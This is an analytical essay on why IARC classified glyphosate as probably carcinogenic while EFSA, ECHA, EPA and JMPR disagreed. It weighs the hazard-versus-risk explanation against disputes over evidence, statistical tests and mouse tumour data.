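# Hazard and risk in the IARC glyphosate dispute, and what it suggests for listing AI capabilities

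## Hazard, risk and the 2015 classification of glyphosate

Glyphosate is a weedkiller, best known as the active ingredient in Roundup. It blocks an enzyme in plants and kills nearly all kinds of weeds and grasses. Farmers, foresters and the crews who keep railway lines clear use it. It is one of the most widely used and studied herbicides, according to *Glyphosate*, a page by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

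The World Health Organization (WHO) has its own cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). In March 2015 IARC put glyphosate among the substances it calls "probably carcinogenic to humans". By November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had reached the opposite conclusion, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later did. The usual explanation is that IARC judges hazard while regulators judge risk, and that the public confused the two. How far that explanation holds matters beyond pesticides, because a treaty that listed dangerous AI capabilities might cause the same confusion.

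### Hazard and risk

IARC publishes its evaluations in a series called the Monographs and sets out the rules for them in the Preamble. The Preamble (IARC, 2019) defines a cancer hazard as "an agent that is capable of causing cancer", and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure to that agent. An agent can be a chemical, a virus or an occupation such as painting. Exposure means how much of the agent reaches people, how often and for how long. The words mean much the same outside cancer research, where a hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances, however unlikely, and risk is the probability and severity of that harm, given people's exposure and protection.

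EPA's *Assessing Human Health Risk from Pesticides*, a public guide to the agency's methods, uses aspirin to illustrate the difference between hazard and risk. A small dose can help a person, while a very large one can kill. The hazard is the same in both cases because the substance is the same, but the risk changes with the exposure. EPA adds that even a very low dose may kill some individuals, so risk also depends on vulnerability, which is how badly a given exposure would harm the particular people who receive it.

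EPA compresses all this into a formula, risk = toxicity × exposure. The formula gets the extreme cases right. A violent poison that nobody touches carries no risk, and neither does any quantity of a harmless substance. Between the extremes it is only a rough guide, since doubling a dose need not double the harm. Finding out what a larger dose does is a separate piece of work within a risk assessment, the full procedure that leads from a suspicion about a substance to a conclusion about likely harm. The US National Research Council divided that procedure into four steps in 1983, and EPA still follows them:

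1. Hazard identification asks whether exposure to the substance can cause a particular harm, such as cancer or birth defects.
2. Dose-response assessment relates the size of the dose to the likelihood and severity of the harm. Here assessors estimate potency, which is how much harm a given dose does.
3. Exposure assessment measures or estimates how much of the substance people take in, how often and for how long. Assessors often err on the side of caution: for residues in food, according to EPA's *Glyphosate*, the agency frequently assumes that farmers have treated every acre of a crop and that residues stand at the legal maximum.
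4. Risk characterisation combines the earlier results into a conclusion about likely harm, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

IARC's working groups carry out only hazard identification. They may describe how cancer rates vary with dose within the range that studies have covered, but the Preamble puts extrapolation to lower doses, or from animals to people, outside their scope. They identify hazards even where the risk looks low because, according to the Preamble, low exposure may be very widespread and exposure levels in many populations are unknown. IARC does not recommend laws or policies. It holds that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action", either directly or through a risk assessment, and leaves governments to choose between the two.

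### What IARC's groups rank

IARC places each agent it evaluates in one of four groups. Group 1 is for agents that are carcinogenic to humans, Group 2A for those that are probably carcinogenic and Group 2B for those that are possibly carcinogenic. Group 3 is for agents that are "not classifiable", often because the research has large gaps, and the label does not mean that they are safe. There used to be a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic". *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) includes it in a comparison of IARC's scheme with the European one. The 2019 Preamble has no such group, but a working group may instead add a sentence saying that an agent is well studied and shows no evidence of carcinogenic activity.

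The groups rank how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer, not how potent the agent is. IARC (2025) gives the example of tobacco smoking and processed meat, which are both in Group 1 because the evidence that they cause cancer is convincing. But long-term smoking carries a much higher risk of cancer than long-term consumption of processed meat.

According to the Preamble, the word "probably" in the Group 2A label has "no quantitative significance" and marks only a greater strength of evidence than "possibly". A Group 2A classification therefore does not mean that an agent has a better than even chance of being a carcinogen, let alone that someone exposed to it will probably fall ill.

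A working group classifies an agent by separately grading studies of people, experiments on animals, and mechanistic evidence, which concerns how the agent acts on cells and their DNA. Evidence from studies of people is "sufficient" if it establishes a causal link and chance, bias and confounding can be ruled out with reasonable confidence. Confounding occurs when another factor produces the apparent link, such as a second pesticide that the same farmers also spray. The evidence is "limited" if there is a positive association and a causal link is credible, but chance, bias or confounding could still explain it. Evidence from animals is generally "sufficient" if treated animals developed more malignant tumours in at least two species, or in at least two independent studies of one species.

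Sufficient evidence in humans is enough to put an agent in Group 1. Limited evidence in humans leads to Group 2A when there is also sufficient evidence in animals, because the animal evidence corroborates the human evidence. The human studies suggest that the agent causes cancer but cannot establish it, and the animal experiments, in which researchers control the dose, show separately that it can produce tumours. Either finding alone would ordinarily lead to Group 2B.

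Under the 2019 rules, strong mechanistic evidence can replace one of the two findings for Group 2A, provided that some of the evidence comes from exposed people or from human cells or tissues. IARC's pesticide meeting in autumn 2025, its first in ten years, illustrates this rule. The herbicide atrazine had limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals, so IARC put it in Group 2A, where glyphosate already was. The fungicide vinclozolin had sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence from experimental systems but inadequate evidence in humans, so IARC put it in Group 2B.

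### The meeting of March 2015

Seventeen experts from 11 countries met at IARC in Lyon from 3 to 10 March 2015 to evaluate five organophosphate pesticides: glyphosate, diazinon, malathion, parathion and tetrachlorvinphos. For glyphosate, the group considered about 1,000 publications and other sources, according to IARC (2015). The members screened these for relevance, and the monograph cites 269.

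The working group judged the evidence in humans to be limited. Studies of people who had used glyphosate products, many of them at work, showed a positive association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and the association was statistically significant when the group combined the data from all the available studies. The group judged the evidence in animals to be sufficient. In mice given pure glyphosate, the number of cancers rose with the dose, and some of the tumours were of types that are very rare in untreated animals. The group also found strong evidence that glyphosate and the commercial mixtures containing it are genotoxic, meaning they damage genetic material. The limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals were enough to place glyphosate in Group 2A, and the genotoxicity finding supported that classification.

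IARC says the classification "indicates the strength of evidence that glyphosate can cause cancer", while the probability of developing a cancer depends on the type and extent of exposure and on the strength of the agent's effect. Group 2A expresses neither exposure nor potency, so it cannot be used to work out a gardener's chance of illness.

The title of the series fitted this explanation badly. In 1971 IARC's governing council had resolved to prepare monographs on "the evaluation of carcinogenic risk of chemicals to man". IARC dropped the reference to chemicals in 1988 but kept the word "risks" until 2019, when "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" became "identification of carcinogenic hazards". The glyphosate volume, number 112, therefore came out in a series on the evaluation of carcinogenic risks to humans. A slide in *IARC's Evaluation of Glyphosate* (Portier, 2016) shows that the rules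 then in force had the same title.

IARC knew of the mismatch. The older Preamble described the Monographs as an exercise in evaluating hazards, "despite the historical presence of the word 'risks' in the title". *IARC adds to ‘risk’ vs ‘hazard’ confusion*, an article on the advocacy site Genetic Literacy Project, quotes this passage and criticizes the agency for it. The criticism is fair to a point, since the clarification was inside the volume while the word "risks" was on the cover. But this doesn't show that the title misled anyone, and most people who heard about glyphosate in 2015 probably never saw the volume.

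### The other agencies and their conclusions

In the European Union, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) judges the hazard of pesticide substances and EFSA judges their risk. Despite its name, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment assesses whether a substance belongs in one or more hazard classes (ECHA, 2022). Ryan and Rasenberg (2023), who both work at ECHA, present the two agencies' tasks as a sequence in *EU hazard classification of glyphosate*. ECHA first settles the intrinsic properties of the substance, and EFSA then combines the result with information about use. The European Commission then decides whether to approve the substance, and national authorities decide on each product that contains it. The current EU approval of glyphosate runs until 15 December 2033.

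In 2015, EFSA reported before ECHA did, and its assessment included its own hazard identification. Its conclusion was therefore about hazard, as the wording quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Glyphosate herbicide not an ‘endocrine disruptor’, European Food Safety Authority concludes* (2017) shows. ECHA's committee later declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen but kept its hazard classifications for serious eye damage and lasting toxicity to aquatic life, according to IFT's *European Chemicals Agency concludes glyphosate is not a carcinogen*.

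In the United States, the EPA performs all four steps itself. It may register a pesticide, which allows its sale, only if the product meets a safety standard in federal law when used as the label directs.

The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), an expert body that WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, assesses pesticide residues in food. WHO is therefore involved in judging both hazard, through IARC, and risk from diet, through JMPR. In 2016 JMPR concluded, without contradicting itself, that it could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, and that a cancer risk to people from their food was unlikely.

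In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian research centre, reported that rats developed several types of tumour after drinking water containing glyphosate, even at doses that EU regulators regard as safe. Henderson reported in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that ECHA's committee examined the study and kept its earlier view, which is the latest European conclusion.

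| Date | Body | Conclusion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | IARC | Probably carcinogenic to humans (Group 2A) | IARC |
| November 2015 | EFSA | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans | Genetic Literacy Project |
| 2016 | JMPR | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans through diet | Tarazona and colleagues |
| March 2017 | ECHA | Evidence does not meet the criteria for a carcinogen | IFT |
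| December 2017 | EPA | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans | EPA |
| February 2020 | EPA | Unlikely to be a human carcinogen (interim decision, withdrawn in September 2022) | EPA |
| May 2022 | ECHA | Classification as a carcinogen not justified | EFSA |
| July 2023 | EFSA | No critical health concerns | Henderson |
| September 2026 | ECHA | New rat study does not change the 2022 conclusion | Henderson |

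Several of these conclusions, ECHA's above all, concern the hazard itself, so the agencies cannot have differed from IARC only by answering another question.

EPA's position is less settled than its entries suggest. In June 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the human-health part of the interim decision, and that September the agency withdrew the whole decision. EPA said then that its cancer finding remained the same and that it would explain the finding better. EPA is now preparing a new health assessment. In August, EPA (2026) scheduled it for late 2026. A month later, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) gave early 2027 as the expected date and reported that EPA would draw on research from the US health department.

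On 20 November 2026 the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, a branch of that department, released its own three-volume analysis, which Barolini (2026), in *Glifosato, un istituto federale degli Stati Uniti ne conferma la cancerogenicità*, describes as covering humans, animals and the coherence of the evidence. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, reports that the researchers found strong evidence of cancer in animals and, in humans, positive associations with cancers such as non-Hodgkin lymphoma, though with some inconsistency between studies. The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, replies that the documents contain no new data and that the existing data show little sign of a link. The campaigners agree that the institute reviewed old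 studies and ran no new ones. Its reviews do not change glyphosate's registration, over which EPA has sole authority.

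## The view that the agencies answered different questions

Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's working group on glyphosate, explained its finding to NPR within days of the announcement. He says in Alabama Public Radio's *A Top Weedkiller Could Cause Cancer. Should We Be Scared?* that a hazard assessment examines whether a substance could cause damage "in some circumstance, at some level of exposure". IARC does not try to determine how often people meet such circumstances. The reporter concluded that glyphosate probably could cause cancer in humans, not that it probably does. Blair also pointed out that society accepts many hazards of this kind. IARC says that wood fires at home, night shifts and work as a hairdresser probably cause cancer too.

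When EFSA published its contrary conclusion that November, specialists used the same distinction to reconcile the two agencies' findings. Both agencies were likely to be right, but only in their own contexts, according to a Reuters article carried by Lincoln Daily News. Peter Jenkinson, a genotoxicologist at a chemicals consultancy, told Reuters that the two opinions looked contrary but were "not directly comparable". Australia's pesticide regulator, APVMA, likewise tells the public that IARC's assessments cannot be directly compared with the risk assessments that regulators complete before registering a product.

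People who agree on little else accept this explanation. Blair used it to explain IARC's finding. Colin Berry, a pathologist who had been a consultant for Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, used it to criticize the agency, telling Reuters that glyphosate's risk was low and that IARC's reports only worried people. The explanation is also appealing because it implies that nobody was wrong. But the specialists did not say it fully explained the dispute. Reuters gave it alongside two other reasons, that the agencies had considered different evidence and used different methods. An article in The Conversation called risk assessment the most important difference, because the other agencies considered the extent of exposure and IARC did not.

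### A real hazard and a small risk

California's treatment of glyphosate shows in numbers how both sides could be right. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) accepted IARC's finding and listed glyphosate as a carcinogen in July 2017. State law requires businesses to warn people they expose to a listed chemical, unless the exposure is insignificant. OEHHA therefore calculated a "no significant risk level", the daily intake that would cause one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for life. OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) puts this level at 1,100 micrograms (µg) a day for glyphosate.

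That figure comes from a single experiment. Researchers fed glyphosate to groups of 50 male mice for two years, at 0, 100, 300 or 1,000 milligrams (mg) per kilogram of body weight a day. Four mice in the highest group developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, and none in the other groups did. Scientists dispute whether glyphosate caused these tumours, but OEHHA agreed with IARC that it had. The calculation then ran as follows:

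1. OEHHA fitted a curve to the results and estimated the dose that would give tumours to an extra 5% of mice. To be cautious, it took the lower end of the statistical range for that dose, which works out at about 557 mg per kg a day.
2. It divided 5% by that dose to get the potency in mice, an added lifetime risk of 0.0000897 for each mg per kg a day.
3. It assumed that the same dose per kilogram has more effect in a larger animal, and multiplied the potency by the fourth root of the ratio of body weights. For a person of 70 kg and a mouse of 30 g, that factor is about 7, so the human potency is 0.00062.
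4. It divided the benchmark risk of 1 in 100,000 by the human potency. The answer is about 0.016 mg per kg a day, or 1,129 µg for a person of 70 kg, which OEHHA rounded to 1,100.

The same potency can turn a measured intake into a risk. Buekers, Remy and colleagues (2022), in *Glyphosate and AMPA in Human Urine of HBM4EU Aligned Studies*, analysed urine from children aged 6 to 11 in five European countries. The children probably took in most of their glyphosate with food and water. In Cyprus, where the levels were highest, 5% of the children had more than 1.03 µg per litre. People pass only about 1% of the glyphosate they swallow into their urine, and the researchers cautiously assumed 0.57%, the lowest share in a study of volunteers. They also assumed 0.7 litres of urine a day and a body weight of 30 kg. The intake is then:

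1.03 × 0.7 ÷ (30 × 0.0057) ≈ 4.2 µg per kg a day

Multiplying this intake by California's potency gives a lifetime cancer risk of about 2.6 in a million, if the intake continues for life. The median child had roughly 0.1 µg per litre or less, which implies a risk of about one in four million. Someone can therefore agree with IARC that glyphosate causes cancer and still believe that residues in food will give almost nobody cancer.

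Potency explains much of the gap between glyphosate's carcinogen label and its no significant risk level. California's list also includes TCDD, a dioxin, whose no significant risk level is 0.000005 µg a day. OEHHA estimates that a person can take in 220 million times as much glyphosate as TCDD for the same risk.

These figures assume that risk is proportional to dose, so a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk and no dose is entirely safe. OEHHA extrapolated from a dose whose human equivalent is about 19,000 times the Cypriot intake. To justify the assumption, it relied on IARC's finding that glyphosate damages genetic material, and it saw no better-supported alternative. Consultants for Scotts, a garden products company, objected that one cannot determine the shape of the curve at lower doses from an experiment with tumours only at the top dose. OEHHA's *Final Statement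 of Reasons* replies that the model fits the data very well. It does, but a model can easily fit counts of zero in three groups and four in the top-dose group. If glyphosate causes no tumours below some threshold, the risk from food may be zero even though the hazard remains.

The estimate could also be too low. OEHHA based it on mice because the human studies recorded whether people had used glyphosate, or for how long, but not their doses. If people are more sensitive to glyphosate than the scaled-up mouse data imply, the estimate understates the risk. Figures for schoolchildren are also a poor guide to the risk for farmers who spray glyphosate, and many of the studies that troubled IARC were of people who used it at work.

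Whether a risk is small enough to ignore is partly a value judgement, as the epidemiologist David Coggon told Reuters. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, asked OEHHA for a level of 10 µg a day, with a tenfold margin for children and a benchmark of one case in a million. A 30 kg child with the Cypriot intake would take in about 126 µg a day. That is far below California's level but more than twelve times the level the campaigners requested. Monsanto wanted no limit. It told OEHHA that glyphosate does not cause cancer, so no amount poses a significant cancer risk, when it could have accepted the hazard finding and argued only about exposure.

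### WHO's two panels

JMPR, the panel on pesticide residues, fits the common explanation best of all the bodies that seemed to contradict IARC. WHO planned the panel's May 2016 meeting after IARC had classified glyphosate and two other pesticides. The panel found that glyphosate was not carcinogenic in rats but was unsure about mice at very high doses, so its findings leave open the possibility that glyphosate is a hazard, as IARC concluded. The panel's conclusion about risk covers only what people eat. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Asked To Square Its Position On Herbicide* quotes the panel's conclusion that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans from exposure through the diet".

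WHO's *Food safety* (2016) calls the two panels' work "different, yet complementary". JMPR sets a safe daily intake, which governments use to limit the residues allowed on crops.

Even so, JMPR reviewed the evidence for itself, including the evidence on genotoxicity. It read unpublished studies as well as published ones, and gave most weight to experiments in which living mammals had swallowed the substance and less to work on distant species such as caimans. IARC had found strong evidence that glyphosate is genotoxic, while JMPR thought it unlikely to be genotoxic at the exposures expected from food. These conclusions are compatible only because JMPR's is limited to those exposures. JMPR also concluded less from the mouse studies, saying only that it could not rule out cancer, while IARC found "sufficient" evidence of it.

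AgroPages' *IARC scientist reaffirms glyphosate's link to cancer* quotes an IARC scientist who complained that JMPR had considered "a very narrow angle of exposure from daily food". He was right that the scope was narrow, and JMPR's conclusion does not establish that glyphosate is safe for farm workers. But JMPR's remit was dietary exposure, so his complaint is not an objection to its conclusion.

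### The sentences side by side

EFSA's conclusion of 2015 looks almost the same as JMPR's, but the difference between them is crucial.

| Body | Wording | Subject | Compatible with IARC's finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | "probably carcinogenic to humans" | Hazard | – |
| EFSA, 2015 | "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans" | Hazard | No |
| JMPR, 2016 | "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans from exposure through the diet" | Risk from food | Yes |
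| EPA, 2016 draft | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans at doses relevant to risk assessment | Hazard within a range of doses | Yes |
| EPA, 2017 | "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" | Hazard | No, as worded |
| ECHA, 2022 | Classification as a carcinogen not justified | Hazard | No |

EFSA wrote "hazard" where JMPR wrote "risk", and it did not limit its conclusion to any particular exposure. EFSA used the word deliberately, and its announcement defined a hazard as a substance or activity with "the potential to cause adverse effects". Its report added that the evidence did not support classifying glyphosate for carcinogenic potential, and in EU law such classification concerns only hazard. Some journalists immediately lost the distinction. Nature News' *Debate rages over herbicide's cancer risk* (2015) opens by reporting that EFSA found a cancer "risk" unlikely, and a few paragraphs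 later quotes the sentence about hazard.

Coggon told Nature News that EFSA is mainly concerned with whether a pesticide poses an unacceptable risk when people use it as approved. This describes the agency's job correctly, but EFSA had already disagreed with IARC at the earlier step of hazard identification.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) prepared much of the European assessment. Its *Frequently asked questions regarding the different assessments of the carcinogenic effect* contrasts IARC's "purely hazard-based analysis" with BfR's own risk-based one. But the same page reports that most of the European experts saw no need to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen, and it describes such classification as hazard-based. The contrast between hazard and risk therefore cannot explain the experts' conclusion.

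Tarazona and colleagues, staff of EFSA and BfR, rejected the idea that both sides could be right about the hazard. They write that a hazard is intrinsic to a substance, so they expect it to be "equivalent in all evaluations". They also show that the European and IARC schemes define sufficient and limited evidence in similar ways, and that the European definition of limited evidence came from IARC. IARC's Group 2A corresponds roughly to the EU's Category 1B, for substances "presumed" to be able to cause cancer in humans. ECHA put glyphosate in neither that category nor the weaker one below it.

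If IARC's question made substances look more dangerous, IARC should usually classify them more strictly than the EU does. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both had assessed and found equivalent classifications for about half. Where the two differed, the EU was stricter for 14 pesticides and IARC for 11. Most of those 11 came from IARC's recent volumes, so IARC may have been getting stricter relative to the EU, but the overall record does not suggest that its question led to stricter classifications.

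EPA is a harder case because its phrase "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" is a category from its own cancer guidelines, and so belongs to hazard identification. The agency had earlier put glyphosate in an even blunter category, "evidence of noncarcinogenicity for humans", according to OEHHA's *Summary of the Public Health Goal for Glyphosate*. However, the draft assessment of September 2016 limited the conclusion to doses relevant to human health risk assessment. A substance could fit that description and still cause tumours at very high doses, which is close to JMPR's position. EPA revised its assessment after taking advice from a scientific panel, according to Grain SA (2019), and the conclusion of December 2017 is not limited by dose.

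EPA also considered the risk from all uses of glyphosate and all routes of exposure, and separately concluded that there were no risks of concern. IARC could accept that conclusion without changing its own classification, but it could not accept EPA's cancer category, so the common explanation accounts only for EPA's conclusion about risk.

Even Kabat (2019), who criticises IARC for ignoring dose, denies in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?* that the distinction between hazard and risk is the main explanation for the glyphosate classification.

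A disagreement about the hazard also affects the estimate of risk. In 2015 the EU set its acceptable daily intake at 0.5 mg per kg of body weight, based on developmental harm in rabbits, not cancer. Under California's estimate of glyphosate's cancer potency, a lifetime at that intake would carry a cancer risk of about 31 in 100,000, or 31 times the state's benchmark. The people in the European urine studies took in far less, so the difference between the two assessments matters little for their diets. But the EU regulators could call 0.5 mg per kg acceptable only because they had already decided that glyphosate was not a carcinogen.

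The agencies also differed in a way unrelated to hazard and risk. IARC evaluated both glyphosate and the products that contain it, while EFSA evaluated glyphosate alone. In a statement quoted by Snopes (2018), EFSA gave this as a reason for the disagreement and said other ingredients had probably caused some of the DNA damage seen in tests of products. The difference could help explain the disagreement over the human studies, since farmers spray products rather than pure glyphosate, but not the disagreement over the mice, which ate glyphosate that was 98.6% pure.

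José Tarazona, who headed EFSA's pesticides unit, told Nature News in 2015 that his team had taken IARC's assessment very seriously, but that "based on different evidence we have a different conclusion".

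## The view that the agencies disagreed about the hazard itself

Tarazona was talking about different evidence, not different questions, and his opponents also treated the dispute as one about evidence. In 2016 a large group of scientists, including members of IARC's working group, published a commentary saying that serious flaws in EFSA's assessment had led the agency to misjudge glyphosate's potential to cause cancer. Tarazona and colleagues defended the assessment a year later. Both sides took the dispute to be about hazard identification.

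Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Tarazona and his co-authors were defending their own employers' assessment, and three of the commentary's authors were advising a US law firm involved in glyphosate lawsuits.

Tarazona and colleagues say that assessors can reach different conclusions because they have different evidence, use different methods or interpret ambiguous results differently. All three happened with glyphosate, but interpretation mattered more than Tarazona's remark to Nature News suggests.

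### The experiments each side counted

Regulators require long-term animal tests before they approve a pesticide, so companies paid for nearly all the experiments that tested whether glyphosate causes cancer in animals. By 2015 only one such experiment with pure glyphosate had appeared in a scientific journal, and it showed no significant increase in tumours in rats. IARC admits only public evidence, so it relied on summaries of company experiments that EPA had published in 1993 and JMPR in 2004. These gave it two experiments on mice and four on rats. EFSA had the companies' full reports, including reports of five more experiments that it considered valid, two on mice and three on rats.

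The commentary objected that outsiders could not check conclusions drawn from confidential reports, and that the European report named no authors and had almost all its references blacked out. These are fair complaints about openness, but they do not show that the conclusions were wrong.

Some of the five extra experiments added to the case against glyphosate. Tarazona and colleagues list four valid mouse experiments, and for each of three cancers (kidney tumours, malignant lymphomas and haemangiosarcomas) the number of tumours in males rose significantly with the dose in two of the four. IARC had relied on one of the kidney results and one of the haemangiosarcoma results, and had seen neither of the lymphoma results. The full set would have given IARC more positive experiments to consider as well as more negative ones. EFSA's conclusion therefore depended on its reasons for discounting the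 increases, not just on having more data.

The two sides also disagreed about which experiments were sound. The EU rejected one on Swiss mice because a virus had probably infected the animals, but Portier (2020), in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*, accepted it. Portier, who attended IARC's 2015 meeting as an invited specialist and later advised the law firm, identified 21 long-term experiments and reanalysed 13. He left out the others, including two from the 1970s that EPA thought someone had probably falsified. He reports 37 significant increases in tumours across the 13 experiments, but he tested many kinds of tumour in both sexes, so some of those tests would have come out positive by chance.

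The two sides sometimes interpreted the same animal data differently. In 2015 an industry-sponsored review, *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate*, made public tumour counts from 14 company experiments. In one experiment, which ended in 1996, more male rats had keratoacanthomas, a type of skin tumour, in the highest-dose group than in the control group, which received no glyphosate. The reviewers compared those two groups and called the increase statistically non-significant. Portier tested for a trend across all the doses and calls it significant, with a p-value of 0.029. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the substance has no effect, and scientists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

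Tarazona and colleagues think different evidence also explains some of the other disagreements in their comparison of 53 pesticides. (They count 29 equivalent classifications and 25 that differed, which makes 54, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.) An evaluation that raises a concern often prompts new experiments, which the next agency to assess the pesticide can use. But most of IARC's stricter classifications were recent, which left little time for new experiments, so differences in interpretation may account for more of those cases.

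### Kidney tumours in 198 mice

The choice of statistical test was at the centre of the argument about animals. In an experiment reported in 1983, Knezevich and Hogan fed glyphosate to mice for two years. A panel of pathologists later re-examined the slides and counted these kidney tumours in the males:

| Dose (mg per kg of body weight a day) | 0 | 157 | 814 | 4,841 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male mice with kidney tumours | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

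The simplest analysis is a pairwise comparison of one dose group with the controls. Here, the top dose group had three tumours in 50 mice and the controls had one in 49. If glyphosate had no effect, at least three of those four tumours would still occur in the top group about 32% of the time by chance. With one tumour among the controls, the top group would have needed seven for a significant result. With groups this small, a pairwise comparison can detect only large effects.

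A trend test uses all four groups and asks whether the tumours are concentrated at the higher doses. Suppose that glyphosate does nothing and that the five tumours fall at random among the 198 mice. There are two ways to get a pattern at least as strong as the one observed:

1. The top group gets four or five of the tumours. The probability is 1.5%.
2. The top group gets three and the 814 mg group gets at least one of the other two. The probability is 5.0%.

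Together these give a p-value of 0.065, the figure Portier reports, which is just short of significance. A common approximation to the same test gives 0.034. That probably explains why IARC's working group called the trend significant, although the approximation is unreliable with so few tumours.

The difference between the tests is clearer for the haemangiosarcomas from which California calculated its no significant risk level. All four tumours were in the 50 mice on the highest dose. When that group is compared with the controls alone, chance would put all four there 5.9% of the time, which is not significant. The trend test also uses the 100 mice on lower doses, none of which had the cancer. Among all 200 mice, chance would put all four tumours in the highest-dose group only 0.4% of the time.

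Historical controls are untreated animals from earlier experiments, and they can strengthen or weaken a finding. Portier used them because kidney tumours are rare in untreated mice, so the one tumour among the 1983 controls may have made the background rate look too high. If 1% of untreated mice develop a kidney tumour, the chance that three or more mice in a group of 50 will have one is only about 1.4%. When Portier added the historical data to the trend test, the p-value fell from 0.065 to 0.008.

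The European assessors used historical controls differently. They asked whether the tumour rate in the top group lay within the range of rates in earlier untreated groups, preferably from the same laboratory. The haemangiosarcoma rate of 8% did, so they gave it less weight. One weakness of this method is that a single unusual group can widen the range. The commentary also objected that the published historical data came from the wrong years or, in one case, the wrong strain of mouse, and argued that an experiment's own controls should come first. But Portier's kidney result also depends on historical data and isn't significant without them.

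EFSA's better objection was to the dose. International guidelines recommend a maximum of 1,000 mg per kg a day, and the highest-dose group in the 1983 study received nearly five times as much. That is more than a million times the intake calculated earlier for the highly exposed Cypriot children. The mice gained less weight and had changes in the liver and bladder. Very high doses can kill cells, and repeated tissue repair can then lead to tumours that lower doses would not cause. The commentary replied that slight weight loss does not make a dose excessive, and that nobody had reported such repair in these experiments.

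Even the survival figures could be interpreted in two ways. At the highest dose, 26 of 50 mice lived to the end of the experiment, compared with 20 of 50 controls. This suggests that the dose was not very toxic, but Tarazona and colleagues point out that mice that live longer have more time to develop tumours.

Portier pooled kidney tumour results from five experiments on male mice of the same strain and found a highly significant combined trend (p below 0.001). In the three experiments where tumours increased, the top doses were between 4,348 and 7,470 mg. In the other two, the top doses were below 1,000 mg and no mouse in the top-dose groups had a kidney tumour. Glyphosate may therefore cause kidney tumours only at very high doses, which would still make it a hazard, or the tumours may result from the general toxicity of those doses. EU rules require assessors to consider whether excessive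 toxicity has confounded the result, but IARC's Preamble at the time did not mention this. The agencies therefore applied somewhat different tests here, though both were tests of hazard.

The tumours cannot all be dismissed on grounds of dose. The haemangiosarcomas appeared at about 1,000 mg, and in a 2009 experiment the number of male mice with lymphoma rose from none among the controls to five at 810 mg. EFSA considered those lymphomas inconsistent with the results of the other experiments. At similar doses, the treated mice had two more cases than the controls in two of the other three experiments and two fewer in the third. Lymphoma is also one of the most common cancers in this strain. The animal evidence makes a hazard plausible, but whether it is "sufficient" depends on how much weight one gives to trends that appear in only some experiments.

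Had IARC judged the animal evidence to be only limited, it would ordinarily have put glyphosate in Group 2B, not Group 2A.

### Damage to DNA

If glyphosate damages DNA, it is more likely to have caused the tumours. The EU, unlike IARC, thought such damage unlikely, and the two bodies had selected different experiments.

The EU relied on tests of mammalian cells and on 18 experiments with living rodents. Two of the 18 were positive, both in mice injected in the abdomen with doses of glyphosate that kill many mice. The EU attributed the damage to dying cells. IARC counted 5 positive results in 11 experiments on living mammals. According to Tarazona and colleagues, IARC left out four negative experiments that JMPR had described. IARC also considered tests on other animals and on plants, and blood samples from people exposed to glyphosate products. The commentary replied that the European report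 had left out the evidence of chromosome damage in exposed people and in human cells.

The distinction between glyphosate and the products that contain it matters a great deal here. Tarazona and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of several studies) in which commercial products caused much more chromosome damage than glyphosate alone. The EU's assessors could not rule out that some products, and one of the added ingredients, damage DNA, but they treated this as a matter for the assessment of those products. IARC's method does not separate glyphosate from the other ingredients, partly because studies of farmers cannot.

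In 2019 the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook, who had been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, compared the evidence that EPA and IARC had used. EPA had relied mostly on unpublished tests commissioned by companies, and 99% of those tests were negative. IARC had relied mostly on published tests, and 83 of 118 were positive. EPA also concentrated on pure glyphosate and on the public's exposure through food, while IARC gave much weight to commercial products and considered exposure at work.

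These figures show that Tarazona's explanation works much better for DNA damage than for the animal tumours, because the agencies relied on different evidence about DNA damage. They do not show which agency was right. Companies have an interest in negative results, but journals are more likely to publish positive ones, and a negative test of pure glyphosate and a positive test of Roundup can both be correct.

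### Studies of people who used glyphosate

IARC and EFSA had the same human studies and the same definition of "limited" evidence, but most of the EU's experts called the evidence "very limited" and not enough to justify a classification.

The difference was largely about the value of two kinds of study. In a case-control study, researchers ask people with a disease and similar people without it about their past. They can assemble many cases of a rare cancer, but patients may try harder than healthy people to remember what they sprayed. In a cohort study, researchers record what healthy people use and then wait to see who falls ill. This keeps a diagnosis from affecting what people remember, but it takes many years and a very large number of people to produce enough cases.

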